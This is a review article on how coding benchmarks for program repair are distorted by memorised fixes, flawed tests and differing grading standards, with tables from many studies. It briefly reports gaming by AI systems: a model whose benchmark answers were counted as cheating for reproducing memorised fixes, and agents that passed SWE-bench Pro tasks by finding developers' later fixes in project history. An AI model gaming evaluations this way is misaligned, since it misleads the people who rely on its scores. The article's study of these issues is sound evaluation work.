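Developers of repair systems now use Defects4J-Trans to argue that their results do not depend on memory. *CausalRepair* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system fixed 289 of the benchmark's 483 bugs, compared with 200 for ReinFix and 97 for a plain prompt, all using DeepSeek-V3. These counts show which system handles rewritten code best, but they don't measure the effect of earlier exposure, because a system that fixes 200 rewritten bugs might have fixed 200 or 400 of the originals. The paper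 also reports the matching scores on the original bugs, which allow that comparison.

| System, all with DeepSeek-V3 | Original bugs fixed | Rewritten bugs fixed | Share of fixes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRepair | 313 | 289 | 8% |
| ReinFix | 236 | 200 | 15% |
| Plain prompt | 146 | 97 | 34% |

Another table in the paper gives 157 original fixes for the plain prompt, which would raise its loss to 38%.

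The three systems use the same model and so share whatever it has memorized, yet their losses range from 8% to more than a third. The size of the loss therefore cannot be a direct measure of memorization, because it also depends on what else each system puts in the prompt. CausalRepair runs the failing test, records which statements contribute to the failure, and adds them to the prompt. These statements exclude code that never ran, including everything Li and colleagues inserted under `if (false)`. CausalRepair's small loss may come from this extra information rather than from relying less on memory.

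Wu, Chen and colleagues also point out that Defects4J-Trans appeared in October 2024, after DeepSeek-V3's training cutoff. The model therefore cannot have memorised the rewritten code, but it may have memorised the original fix. If that fix was to stop a loop at `size` instead of at the length of the array, the model can make the same correction after the loop is rewritten as a `while` loop. The fall in score after rewriting can therefore understate the effect of exposure as well as overstate it.

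### Newer tasks in SWE-bench-Live

Testing models on bugs that appeared after training avoids unnatural code. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) built SWE-bench-Live from 1,319 Python issues that users opened in 93 repositories between January 2024 and April 2025. An automated pipeline finds the issues, sets up each project and checks the tests, so the researchers planned to add new tasks every month.

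The agent OpenHands, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved 19.25% of these tasks and, with the same settings, 43.20% of those in SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents may be overfitted to the older benchmark.

Exposure is only one of the differences between the two sets. OpenAI had people remove vague and unfair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-bench-Live relies on automatic checks. The fixes also differ in size. Half of those in SWE-bench-Live change at least 24 lines, whereas about a third of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines. This agent did much worse on larger fixes. It resolved 48% of the new tasks that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file, under 10% of those that needed changes in three or more files, and none of those that needed changes in seven or more.

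A comparison within SWE-bench-Live avoids the difference in filtering. Eight of its repositories, which supply 216 of the tasks, also appear in the original SWE-bench. The agent resolved 22.96% of these tasks and 18.89% of the 1,103 tasks from other repositories. It generally did worse in large repositories, yet the eight shared ones are larger, averaging 223,000 lines of code compared with 68,000 for the others. Zhang and colleagues see this as further evidence of overfitting.

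The 4-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points if we treat the tasks as independent. The real margin is wider because two thirds of the tasks in the familiar group come from two repositories, matplotlib and pylint. Judging by project size, the agent's true advantage in familiar repositories could be larger than 4 points, but we can't tell from project size whether the issues were equally hard.

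The same figures show that familiarity with repositories can explain only a little of the overall gap. Even in the repositories that SWE-bench uses, the agent resolved 23% of the new tasks, about 20 points below its score on SWE-bench Verified. Memory of the older fixes could account for some of those 20 points, but so could Verified's hand-picked tasks and smaller fixes.

On SWE-bench-Live, the agent's resolve rate stayed roughly level from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, with a slight dip at the end of 2024. If the agent had been recalling individual fixes, it should have done better on tasks from before its model's training cutoff. The level rate is evidence against recall only if the model's training data extends into 2024. If the data ended earlier, all the tasks were new to the model, and we would expect a level rate anyway.

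### Familiar names in SWE-bench

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed study of models' memory of SWE-bench. It first tested what models could recall without seeing any code. Each model received a task's identifier and a few pieces of the issue, then more of the issue in rounds. After each round, human experts checked whether the model had produced details that were not in the prompt.

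Every model tested showed signs of earlier exposure on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled part of the actual patch or its tests on more than 18%. The 18% is better evidence of memorised fixes, because the 65% also includes tasks where the model named only the right file or function, which a model that knows Django well might work out from the issue.

The researchers then rephrased the issue, replaced the project's names, changed the order of functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug. Each new name applies across the whole project. In Django, for example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Ledger" replaces "Query" everywhere else. A translation layer converts the agent's commands back to the real names, so the tests still run on the original project. For changes to the code itself, the researchers kept only versions in which tests that had passed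 before still passed and the target bug still made its tests fail.

| Model | Original | All four changes | New names only | Actions per task, original | Actions, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 37.2% | 20 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 40.4% | 11 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | – | 51 | 92 |

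Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini's fell the most, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its result is not comparable with the others. Changing the names caused most of the fall, while rephrasing the issue made almost no difference.

For the two models with a published breakdown, more than 80% of the agents' extra steps went into searching, reading and otherwise exploring the project rather than editing or testing. In one Django task, an agent working with the original names went almost directly to the right file and finished in 37 actions. With the new names, it took 217 actions to produce the same patch. Much of the benefit of exposure therefore seems to come from finding the relevant code faster. A model loses this benefit on an unfamiliar project, even if it is equally good at repairing code there.

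Names also help a reader who has never seen the project. "Query" describes what Django's class does, so replacing it with a less informative name like "Ledger" could slow down even an agent with no memory of Django. De Koning and colleagues replaced names with synonyms and found that renaming alone rarely hurt performance, except for Gemma 2. Their models also received the faulty function directly, so they did not need names to find it.

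To check whether their changes simply make tasks harder, Chen, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It resolved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the changes. This is the best available evidence that the fall on SWE-bench Verified comes from lost familiarity, but 19 successes are too few to settle the question. The model lost 24% of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. The same proportion here would be four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide a loss that small.

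The number of actions is more informative because every task contributes to it, whether or not the agent succeeds. Actions rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks. The changes evidently added far more work for the agent in the projects it was likely to know.

None of the four models was among the most capable of September 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored highest, lost only 8% of its successes, apparently because it explored more and could make up for the missing clues. Stronger models might lose even less, or they might have memorized more.

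### Experiments that separate seen from unseen code

*From Observation to Explanation* (Rahman, 2026) tests whether models do better on code from before their training cutoff than on similar code from after it, as they should if exposure always raised scores. Seven models had to write 400 Python classes from real projects, each from an outline. Their results on older and newer repositories did not differ significantly. They succeeded on 24% to 35% of the classes, compared with 84% to 89% on the made-up classes of the ClassEval benchmark.

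Rahman concludes that memorisation does not explain the gap between real and made-up classes. That is reasonable for a gap of 50 points or more, but the lack of a significant difference does not rule out that memorisation adds a few points. The task also differs from repair, because a model needs to recall far more to write a whole class than to correct a comparison.

A cleaner design compares two versions of one model, only one of which has trained on the code in question. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* does this with an earlier and a later training stage of Olmo-3-32B, an open model. Given only the first line of a function, the later version reproduced more of the function's logic than the amount of copied text would suggest, so a search for copied text would miss some of what a model has learned from a benchmark. The later version also had more training in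 general, which may explain part of its advantage. The experiment measures how well a model reproduces code, not how well it repairs it.

The same design would work for bugs. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same data, add the fixes from a different half of a benchmark to each copy's training data, and compare each copy's scores on the two halves. Unlike rewriting the bugs, this would leave their difficulty unchanged.

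### Why date protection expires

Choosing bugs by date rules out earlier exposure only for models whose training cutoff comes before the bugs. The bugs in ConDefects were all new to the version of ChatGPT with a 2021 training cutoff, but the most recent are from September 2023. De Koning and colleagues give GPT-4o's training cutoff as October 2023, so the dates in ConDefects cannot rule out exposure for GPT-4o or models with later cutoffs.

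GPT-4o may not have trained on the fixes, but the dates no longer rule it out. This uncertainty complicates comparisons over time. If a 2023 model fixed 20% of the bugs in ConDefects and a 2026 model fixed 60%, the improvement could reflect greater ability, exposure to the dataset or both.

A dataset that covers a longer period gradually loses its protection against earlier exposure. The issues in the first release of SWE-bench-Live are spread fairly evenly from January 2024 to 20 April 2025. Slightly less than a quarter of the tasks would be new to a model with a training cutoff at the end of 2024, and none would be new to a model with a cutoff in mid-2025. Evaluators can still protect the score by counting only the tasks from after each model's cutoff, but two models with different cutoffs will then be scored on different tasks.

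Researchers often still describe a dataset as newer than models' training data after that has stopped being true. *DynaFix*, a paper from December 2025, uses a Java dataset called RWB to reduce the risk of leakage and describes its bugs as later than the cutoffs of widely used models. According to Wu, Chen and colleagues, one version of RWB starts in October 2021 and the other in March 2023. By the end of 2025, many widely used models had cutoffs later than both dates.

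Newer bugs can also come from projects a model already knows. All the RWB bugs come from libraries that are also in Defects4J, such as Lang, Codec and jsoup. CausalRepair fixed 70.5% of the bugs in the older version of RWB and 72.4% in the newer, compared with 65% of the single-function bugs in Defects4J. On GitBug-Java, which draws on a wider range of projects, it fixed 55% of the single-function bugs. The datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the differences in fix rate to familiarity, but being newer clearly did not by itself make bugs harder for the system.

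The need for recent bugs also keeps protected datasets small. RWB has 44 bugs in one version and 29 in the other. On the 44-bug version, *DynaFix* estimates that its system scores anywhere from 4 points below ReinFix to 25 points above it, a range too wide to show which is better.

Bugs from private code stay useful as tests for longer, as long as the owner keeps the code out of training data. For public code, the only lasting remedy is to keep adding new bugs, as SWE-bench-Live does. Each edition then has different tasks, so a change in score between editions may come from the tasks rather than the models. Evaluators can check this by running the same older model on every edition, if its developer still offers it.

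## Do the datasets judge a fix by the same standard?

The datasets judge fixes by different standards. Some evaluators count every patch that passes the tests, while others also have people check the patches. The tests vary too, from suites that catch almost any mistake to suites that miss most of them. The four models that Sun and colleagues tested pass the tests about as often on BugsCpp as on the Java student exercises. When people also check the patches, the models' success rate on BugsCpp is one sixth of their rate on the exercises.

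### Patches that pass and patches that are right

For each model and dataset, the study reports how many bugs had at least one plausible patch and how many had at least one correct patch. The table adds these counts across all four models, so each bug appears four times in the totals.

| Dataset | Model–bug pairs | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Correct as a share of plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
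| Defects4J | 1,932 | 482 (24.9%) | 291 (15.1%) | 60% |
| BugsCpp | 424 | 87 (20.5%) | 15 (3.5%) | 17% |
| IntroClass-C | 1,188 | 302 (25.4%) | 282 (23.7%) | 93% |
| IntroClass-Java | 1,188 | 253 (21.3%) | 249 (21.0%) | 98% |
| ConDefects-Java | 2,252 | 348 (15.5%) | 259 (11.5%) | 74% |
| ConDefects-Python | 2,252 | 329 (14.6%) | 255 (11.3%) | 78% |

If a leaderboard counted only passing tests, the drop from Defects4J to BugsCpp would be 4 points instead of nearly 12. The last column also varies by model on BugsCpp, from 6% for LLaMA to 25% for CodeLlama, but it is at least 98% for all four models on IntroClass-Java.

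Tests can show whether a fix to a student exercise is correct because the exercise has few cases to check. In one IntroClass assignment, students write a program that finds the median of three numbers. Counting ties, three numbers can come in 13 orders, so 13 tests, one for each order, cover every case for a program that works by comparing them. A function in a C++ project may handle many kinds of object and change data that other functions use later, and the project's tests check only some of this. Suppose such a function crashes when a setting is missing. A patch that makes it return early stops the crash and passes the test, but it also skips the rest of the function's work.

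The same two people judged the fixes in all the datasets by the same rule, so strictness is unlikely to explain a gap between 17% and 98%. It could account for some of the difference, since reviewers can recognise an equivalent fix more easily in a 20-line program than in a large project.

The choice of standard also affects whether models seem to do better on assignment bugs or on large-project bugs. These are the pooled rates for each model, recalculated from the study's counts:

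| Model | Plausible: large-project | Plausible: assignment | Correct: large-project | Correct: assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 24.3% | 14.7% | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| LLaMA | 18.7% | 2.4% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| StarCoder | 26.5% | 20.1% | 15.1% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 27.2% | 34.5% | 17.0% | 29.5% |

When a fix only has to pass the tests, three of the four models do clearly better on large-project bugs. DeepSeek-Coder still does better on assignments, but by 7 points instead of more than 12. Part of this shift comes from the larger number of attempts at large-project bugs, since extra attempts also give a model more chances to produce a wrong patch that happens to pass. The difference in attempts doesn't affect the comparison between Defects4J and BugsCpp, because the models had 200 attempts on both.

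Even on a single dataset, the standard for judging a fix can change which model ranks first. On the older part of Defects4J, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Coder each found plausible patches for 63 bugs, fewer than either of the other two models. Reviewers accepted LLaMA's patches for 19 of those bugs and DeepSeek-Coder's for 44, which put DeepSeek-Coder first.

### Wrong patches that pass on SWE-bench Verified

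The SWE-bench benchmarks rely on tests alone, so their resolve rates correspond to the plausible column. Someone has to check the passing patches again to find out how many are wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare the studies that have done this in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of 39 sources covering early repair tools through coding agents.

One of these studies, PatchDiff, examined 877 patches from three systems. All the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark runs only some of the tests that the projects' developers wrote. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 patches (8%) failed. The researchers then generated new inputs and compared each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix. The behaviour differed for 260 patches, 215 of which had passed all the developers' tests. Together, the two checks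 cast doubt on 283 patches, or 32%.

Many of those 283 may be correct, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong. The researchers read 77 of the patches that behaved differently and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, which suggests that the issues often don't specify the correct behaviour. The share of wrong patches is therefore probably between 8% and 32%, and reading more patches might not narrow that range much.

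Another study, SWE-ABS, strengthened the benchmark's tests and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%. Before this run, the researchers had checked the new tests for all 500 tasks and revised or removed those for 53 tasks, because they depended on details of the developers' own fix and would have rejected good patches.

These rates are much lower than in BugsCpp, where the models had no correct patch for 83% of the plausible results. SWE-bench's tests may be more thorough, but the systems are also newer, and better models write fewer wrong patches that pass the tests. On the older Defects4J bugs, 70% of DeepSeek-Coder's plausible results were correct, compared with 30% of LLaMA's. The quality of a dataset's tests therefore matters less for a strong model, so a single correction factor for a dataset wouldn't suit every model.

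Wu, Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators record five things about each verdict. The examples come from studies in their audit.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Where the tests came from and whether the system saw them | Of 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed generated tests, 50 failed the hidden tests |
| Which behaviours the tests cover | Generated tests detected the original bug in 59% of tasks, but told every right patch from every wrong one in only 9% |
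| What supplies the expected answers | Generated tests disputed 16 Defects4J patches that reviewers had accepted; the reviewers had been wrong about ten and right about six |
| Whether the tests ran properly | Repairs to the software that reads test logs changed the verdict on 79 SWE-bench Verified patches |
| How people reached a verdict | Five developers judged each of 189 patches and agreed unanimously on 118 |

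Benchmarks usually require each item to have at least one test that fails before the developers' fix and passes after it. The second row shows that a test can meet this requirement and still accept many wrong patches. The 9% figure also has a weakness, because the study used the benchmarks' existing tests to sort patches into right and wrong.

### Tests that reject good fixes

A test can also be too demanding. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the problems (59.4%).

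The tests for 49 problems were too narrow because they required details of the developers' solution that a good fix need not share. For example, one fix to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the problem description never mentions it. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start.

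In another 26 problems, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, a change to SymPy repaired three separate faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

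The 59.4% applies only to OpenAI's sample of problems that a model often failed. Tests that reject good fixes cause such failures, so flawed problems were bound to be common in the sample. If none of the other 362 problems had such flaws, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16%. Even this is higher than the 5% to 10% estimated by the research group Epoch AI. Reviewers may look harder at a problem's tests when they know that a strong model keeps failing it, which could explain part of the difference.

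A small check by the evaluation organisation METR, in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), found far fewer good fixes among the failures. Maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, read 31 AI patches that had failed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of them. With so few issues, the true share of such issues could be as high as 19%. The patches also came from several models, some much weaker than o3, and a weak model's patch usually fails because it is wrong. An unfair test may also make no difference to the verdict, because the patch it rejects can have other faults.

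### Models that already know the answer

A model is more likely to pass narrow tests if it has seen the fix in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the recollection that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1, and the model then implemented it. It had evidently learned about the change in training. If the model solved all 31 problems this way, having seen the fixes would account for 6 points of its score on the 500 problems.

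To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each problem's description, the developers' fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model graded how much new detail each answer revealed. Where the signs of contamination were strong, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

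All three models could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 wrote the fix for a login function in Django after seeing one short phrase from the description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method behind a change to Astropy and quoted the code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's identifier and produced the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

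OpenAI published these examples without reporting how common they are, so they don't show how much any model's score rose because of memorization. A model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning may not recall it while working through a repository, and it may be able to solve the problem without recalling the fix.

### Shorter descriptions on SWE-bench Pro

Deng and colleagues added requirements to the tasks in SWE-bench Pro to prevent such unfair rejections. One task is to add Google Books as a data source to Open Library, an online book catalogue. The added requirements specify that a new function must be named `stage_from_google_books`, and they give the exact form of a web address that no one could guess.

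The researchers also ran two models without the added requirements and function names, leaving only the problem statement.

| Model | Full description | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

With the shorter descriptions, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each lost about two thirds of their successes. That drop is more than twice the paper's average gap between scores on public and company code. GPT-5's lead also shrank from 3.2 points to 0.2, so the benchmark no longer distinguished the two models.

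Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. That must be part of the reason, since a model can't guess an arbitrary function name. But the requirements also explain what the software should do, so a model without them may build the wrong thing. Separating the two causes would require reading the rejected patches. The experiment shows that scores from benchmarks with different amounts of guidance are not comparable, even if the tests and the code are the same.

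### Audits of SWE-bench Pro's tests

The added requirements did not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents then examined these tasks in their working environments, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27% of all public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each task, and this review found 249 broken (34%).

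Some tests were too strict and some descriptions were too vague or misleading, but other tests were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had marked, so they would miss any broken tasks among the other 445.

Models must have passed some of the broken tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, the 531 sound ones make up 73% of the set, but the best score at the time was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. A model that solved every sound task would still have to pass 56 broken ones to reach that score, or 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests could account for some of these passes. Others may have come from memory, lucky guesses or the developers' later fixes, which some agents found in the project history.

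Other audits found many faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who checked the whole public set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. In May 2026, Datacurve reported that SWE-Bench Pro's tests had given the wrong verdict on roughly a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. The two figures are not comparable, because the second counts attempts rather than tasks, and models may attempt a faulty task many times with different results. Datacurve also had an interest in finding faults, because it was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. DeepSWE uses hand-written checks of what the program does, and Epoch AI describes them as independent of any particular implementation.

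The two kinds of error do not simply cancel out. If *t* is the share of tasks that a model truly solves, *r* the share of right solutions that the tests reject, and *a* the share of wrong solutions that they accept, then

score = *t* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*) × *a*

If a dataset's tests reject 10% of correct fixes and accept 20% of wrong ones, a model that correctly fixes 10% of the bugs scores 27%, and one that correctly fixes 90% scores 83%. The measured gap between the models is then 56 points instead of 80. A dataset with less accurate tests can therefore make models look more alike than a dataset with better tests, even if the bugs are equally hard.

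### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Some evaluators now ask whether maintainers would merge a patch into their project's official code. In METR's study, four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests.

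The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged as they stood.

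Some of these patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so they were wrong by any standard. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, so switching from tests to maintainers' judgement would lower its score more than theirs. METR points out that the models had only one attempt, while a human developer can revise a patch after reviewers comment. Many of the rejected patches might need only small changes.

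Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around this standard (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers wrote the tasks and decided what a change must do before they would accept it. A patch that fails any of these *blocking criteria* scores zero, while the score for a patch that meets them all also depends on lesser points such as readability.

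The grading uses ordinary tests to check the program's behaviour and a language model to judge style and design. Another model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, so the grading doesn't reject a good solution over a function name. The evaluators also run the agent's own tests on the original code. These must fail, because a test that passes on the unfixed code can't detect the problem.

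A patch can behave correctly and still score zero. One task was to send all warnings in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The text on the screen was the same, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line would move. Sun and colleagues' reviewers would presumably have called such a patch correct, because it behaves like the reference solution.

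The standard became stricter in October 2026 with Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria than those in the previous version, and all eight models with published scores on both versions scored lower on the new one. The table shows five of them.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
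| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

SWE-2 was third of the eight models on the earlier version and sixth on the new one. Stricter grading is only one possible reason for the drop, since the tasks changed too. The new reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and the tasks come from more projects. Cognition would have to score the same patches by both sets of criteria to isolate the effect of grading.

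Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a report describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. OpenAI criticised a similar requirement in the SymPy task, whose tests also covered faults that the description left out. The difference is whether a competent developer could have inferred the extra work from the description and the code. Evaluators can disagree about that, so the same extra work may count as thoroughness in one benchmark and as an unfair requirement in another.

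Cognition's reviewers also found problems in the developers' own solutions. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and in one case an agent found a security hole in the project's version. Studies that define a correct patch as one equivalent to the developers' fix could therefore count a better patch as wrong when that fix is flawed.

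Student and contest bugs have no real equivalent of a maintainer's judgement, because nobody has to maintain those programs. A contest site accepts an ugly solution if it gives the right answers. An evaluator who used tests for contest bugs and merge decisions for large-project bugs would therefore create a gap just by using different standards. If a model passed the tests on 60% of both kinds of bug, and its merge rate on large-project bugs was lower by METR's 24 points, it would seem to fix 60% of the contest bugs and 36% of the large-project bugs.

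## What do evaluators disclose about their datasets?

Evaluators nearly always disclose which benchmark they used and the overall score. They disclose less about which tasks they left out, how scores differ by project or language, and what the model may have seen in training. Research papers usually discuss contamination, but some of their arguments about it are weak. Epoch AI, an independent tester, publishes unusually full details of how it runs its tests. AI companies mostly announce one score per benchmark.

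### Contamination arguments in research papers

Majdoub and colleagues, whose ASAD system repairs bugs with a team of agents, acknowledge that Defects4J may have been in their models' training data. They argue that memorisation was limited because the highest fix rate was only 32.5%, and they would expect a nearly perfect rate if the models had retrieved memorised fixes.

DeepSeek-V3's score of 32.5% rules out only that the model remembered the fixes for almost all 854 bugs. Its patches passed the tests for 277 bugs, though the reviewers accepted only 223 (26%). The model could have remembered any number of the 277 fixes, from none to all. If it remembered 150 and worked out the other 127, it fixed only 18% of the bugs it did not remember, and memory accounts for more than half of its score.

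Models with middling scores sometimes rely on memory. The security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on a secure-coding benchmark. According to Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 Mythos grade hype*, the model's code worked in 59.8% of cases, but the company counted 38 of 200 answers as cheating, almost all because the model reproduced fixes memorised in training.

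Majdoub and colleagues also cite Ramos and colleagues, who found less memorisation in newer models such as Llama 3. But the 32.5% result is for DeepSeek-V3, and Majdoub and colleagues cite no such evidence for that model. Defects4J files were much more predictable than new Java code even for Llama 3.1, so "similar to unseen code" overstates what Ramos and colleagues found.

Their last argument is that ASAD beat fixed teams of agents at every level of bug complexity, which they would not expect if contamination explained the results. But a better system can also help a model use what it remembers, for example by giving it more attempts. ASAD also did not win at every level, since it fixed 31.3% of medium-complexity Defects4J bugs and a version that always used three agents fixed 32.6%.

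*Multi²Fixer* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct check by testing on bugs from after the training cutoff. Its system repairs bugs that need changes in several places, and with GPT-3.5 it fixed 326 of the 835 bugs in Defects4J. Because most of those bugs are old, the paper also lists the security vulnerabilities from 2022 or later that each tool fixed with the same model. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so these fixes should have been new to it.

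| Tool | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi²Fixer | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| PReMM | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| MultiMend | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| ChatRepair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The ten fixes are good evidence that Multi²Fixer can repair some vulnerabilities without having seen the answer, but they are too few to rank it against PReMM, which also fixed ten. Hu and colleagues point out that Multi²Fixer fixed the most vulnerabilities from 2024, with four to PReMM's two. If the two tools were equally good, six fixes would still split at least that unevenly about 69% of the time.

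The paper does not say how many recent vulnerabilities Multi²Fixer attempted, so the list can't show whether the system does worse on new vulnerabilities than on old ones. Multi²Fixer fixed 30 of the 185 vulnerabilities in the two collections that supplied the list. If 60 of the 185 were recent, it fixed about 17% of the recent ones and 16% of the older ones, and age would have made little difference. If 120 were recent, it fixed about 8% of the recent ones and 31% of the older ones, which would be a reason to suspect contamination.

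If the list includes every recent fix, Multi²Fixer's whole lead over PReMM comes from older vulnerabilities, which is a reason for caution about its advantage. Multi²Fixer fixed 30 vulnerabilities in the two collections and PReMM fixed 19, so few that the pattern could be chance. The date check is also little help in judging the paper's highest Defects4J result, 420 bugs, because that result comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model with a later training cutoff.

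The paper gives more detail about the size of each test. Hu and colleagues copied most of the rival tools' Defects4J scores from earlier papers, but they state how many bugs each tool was tested on and how many patches it was allowed per bug. ChatRepair fixed 162 of 337 selected bugs, or 48%. A reader who assumed it had attempted all 835 would calculate 19%.

Sun and colleagues, who compared four models on large-project and assignment bugs, argue that relative differences remain informative even if the models saw some of the bugs in training. This defence is reasonable when exposure is equal. For example, a model might fix 10% of unseen large-project bugs, 30% of unseen assignment bugs, and 60% of the bugs in either set whose fixes it has seen. If it has seen half the fixes in each set, it will score 35% and 45%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10.

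The defence fails when one dataset has leaked more than the other. If the same model was trained on half of the large-project fixes and none of the assignment fixes, it will score 35% on large-project bugs and 30% on assignment bugs. It will then appear to be better at large-project bugs, although without the leaked fixes it would score three times as high on assignment bugs as on large-project bugs.

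The models in Sun and colleagues' study had probably seen more of the Defects4J fixes than the ConDefects fixes in training, because most Defects4J fixes are much older than the ConDefects contest submissions. If this exposure raised the Defects4J scores more, the study underestimates how well the models do on contest bugs relative to Defects4J bugs. Unequal exposure can also distort comparisons between models, since a model with newer training data may have seen more of the contest fixes.

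### Epoch AI's review of SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI evaluates models on SWE-bench Verified and has also studied the benchmark's contents. Brand and Denain (2025) found in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that its 500 tasks are spread unevenly across 12 repositories. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. Five projects supply more than 80% of the tasks, and the five smallest supply about 8%. A model that improves by 10 points on Django and nowhere else therefore gains almost 5 points overall.

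The tasks are also old. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and some were 12 years old at the time of the review. Partly for this reason, Brand and Denain rate the contamination risk as high.

Most of the tasks are small. When OpenAI created the benchmark, it had developers estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for each fix. The review combines these estimates with the size of the real fixes:

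| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | – |

These time estimates may be too short. In a small check by METR, engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four tasks that the developers had estimated at under 15 minutes. Still, the estimates rise with the amount of code changed, so they are useful for sorting tasks by difficulty even if the times are wrong.

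Brand and Denain also explain how they estimated the share of faulty tasks. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that proportion to all the unsolved tasks gives an error rate of about 6%, which rises to 10% if tasks that only one or two systems solved are faulty just as often. OpenAI's later audit found a higher rate. Both organisations published their samples and criteria, so readers can see that they examined different tasks and may not have judged them equally strictly.

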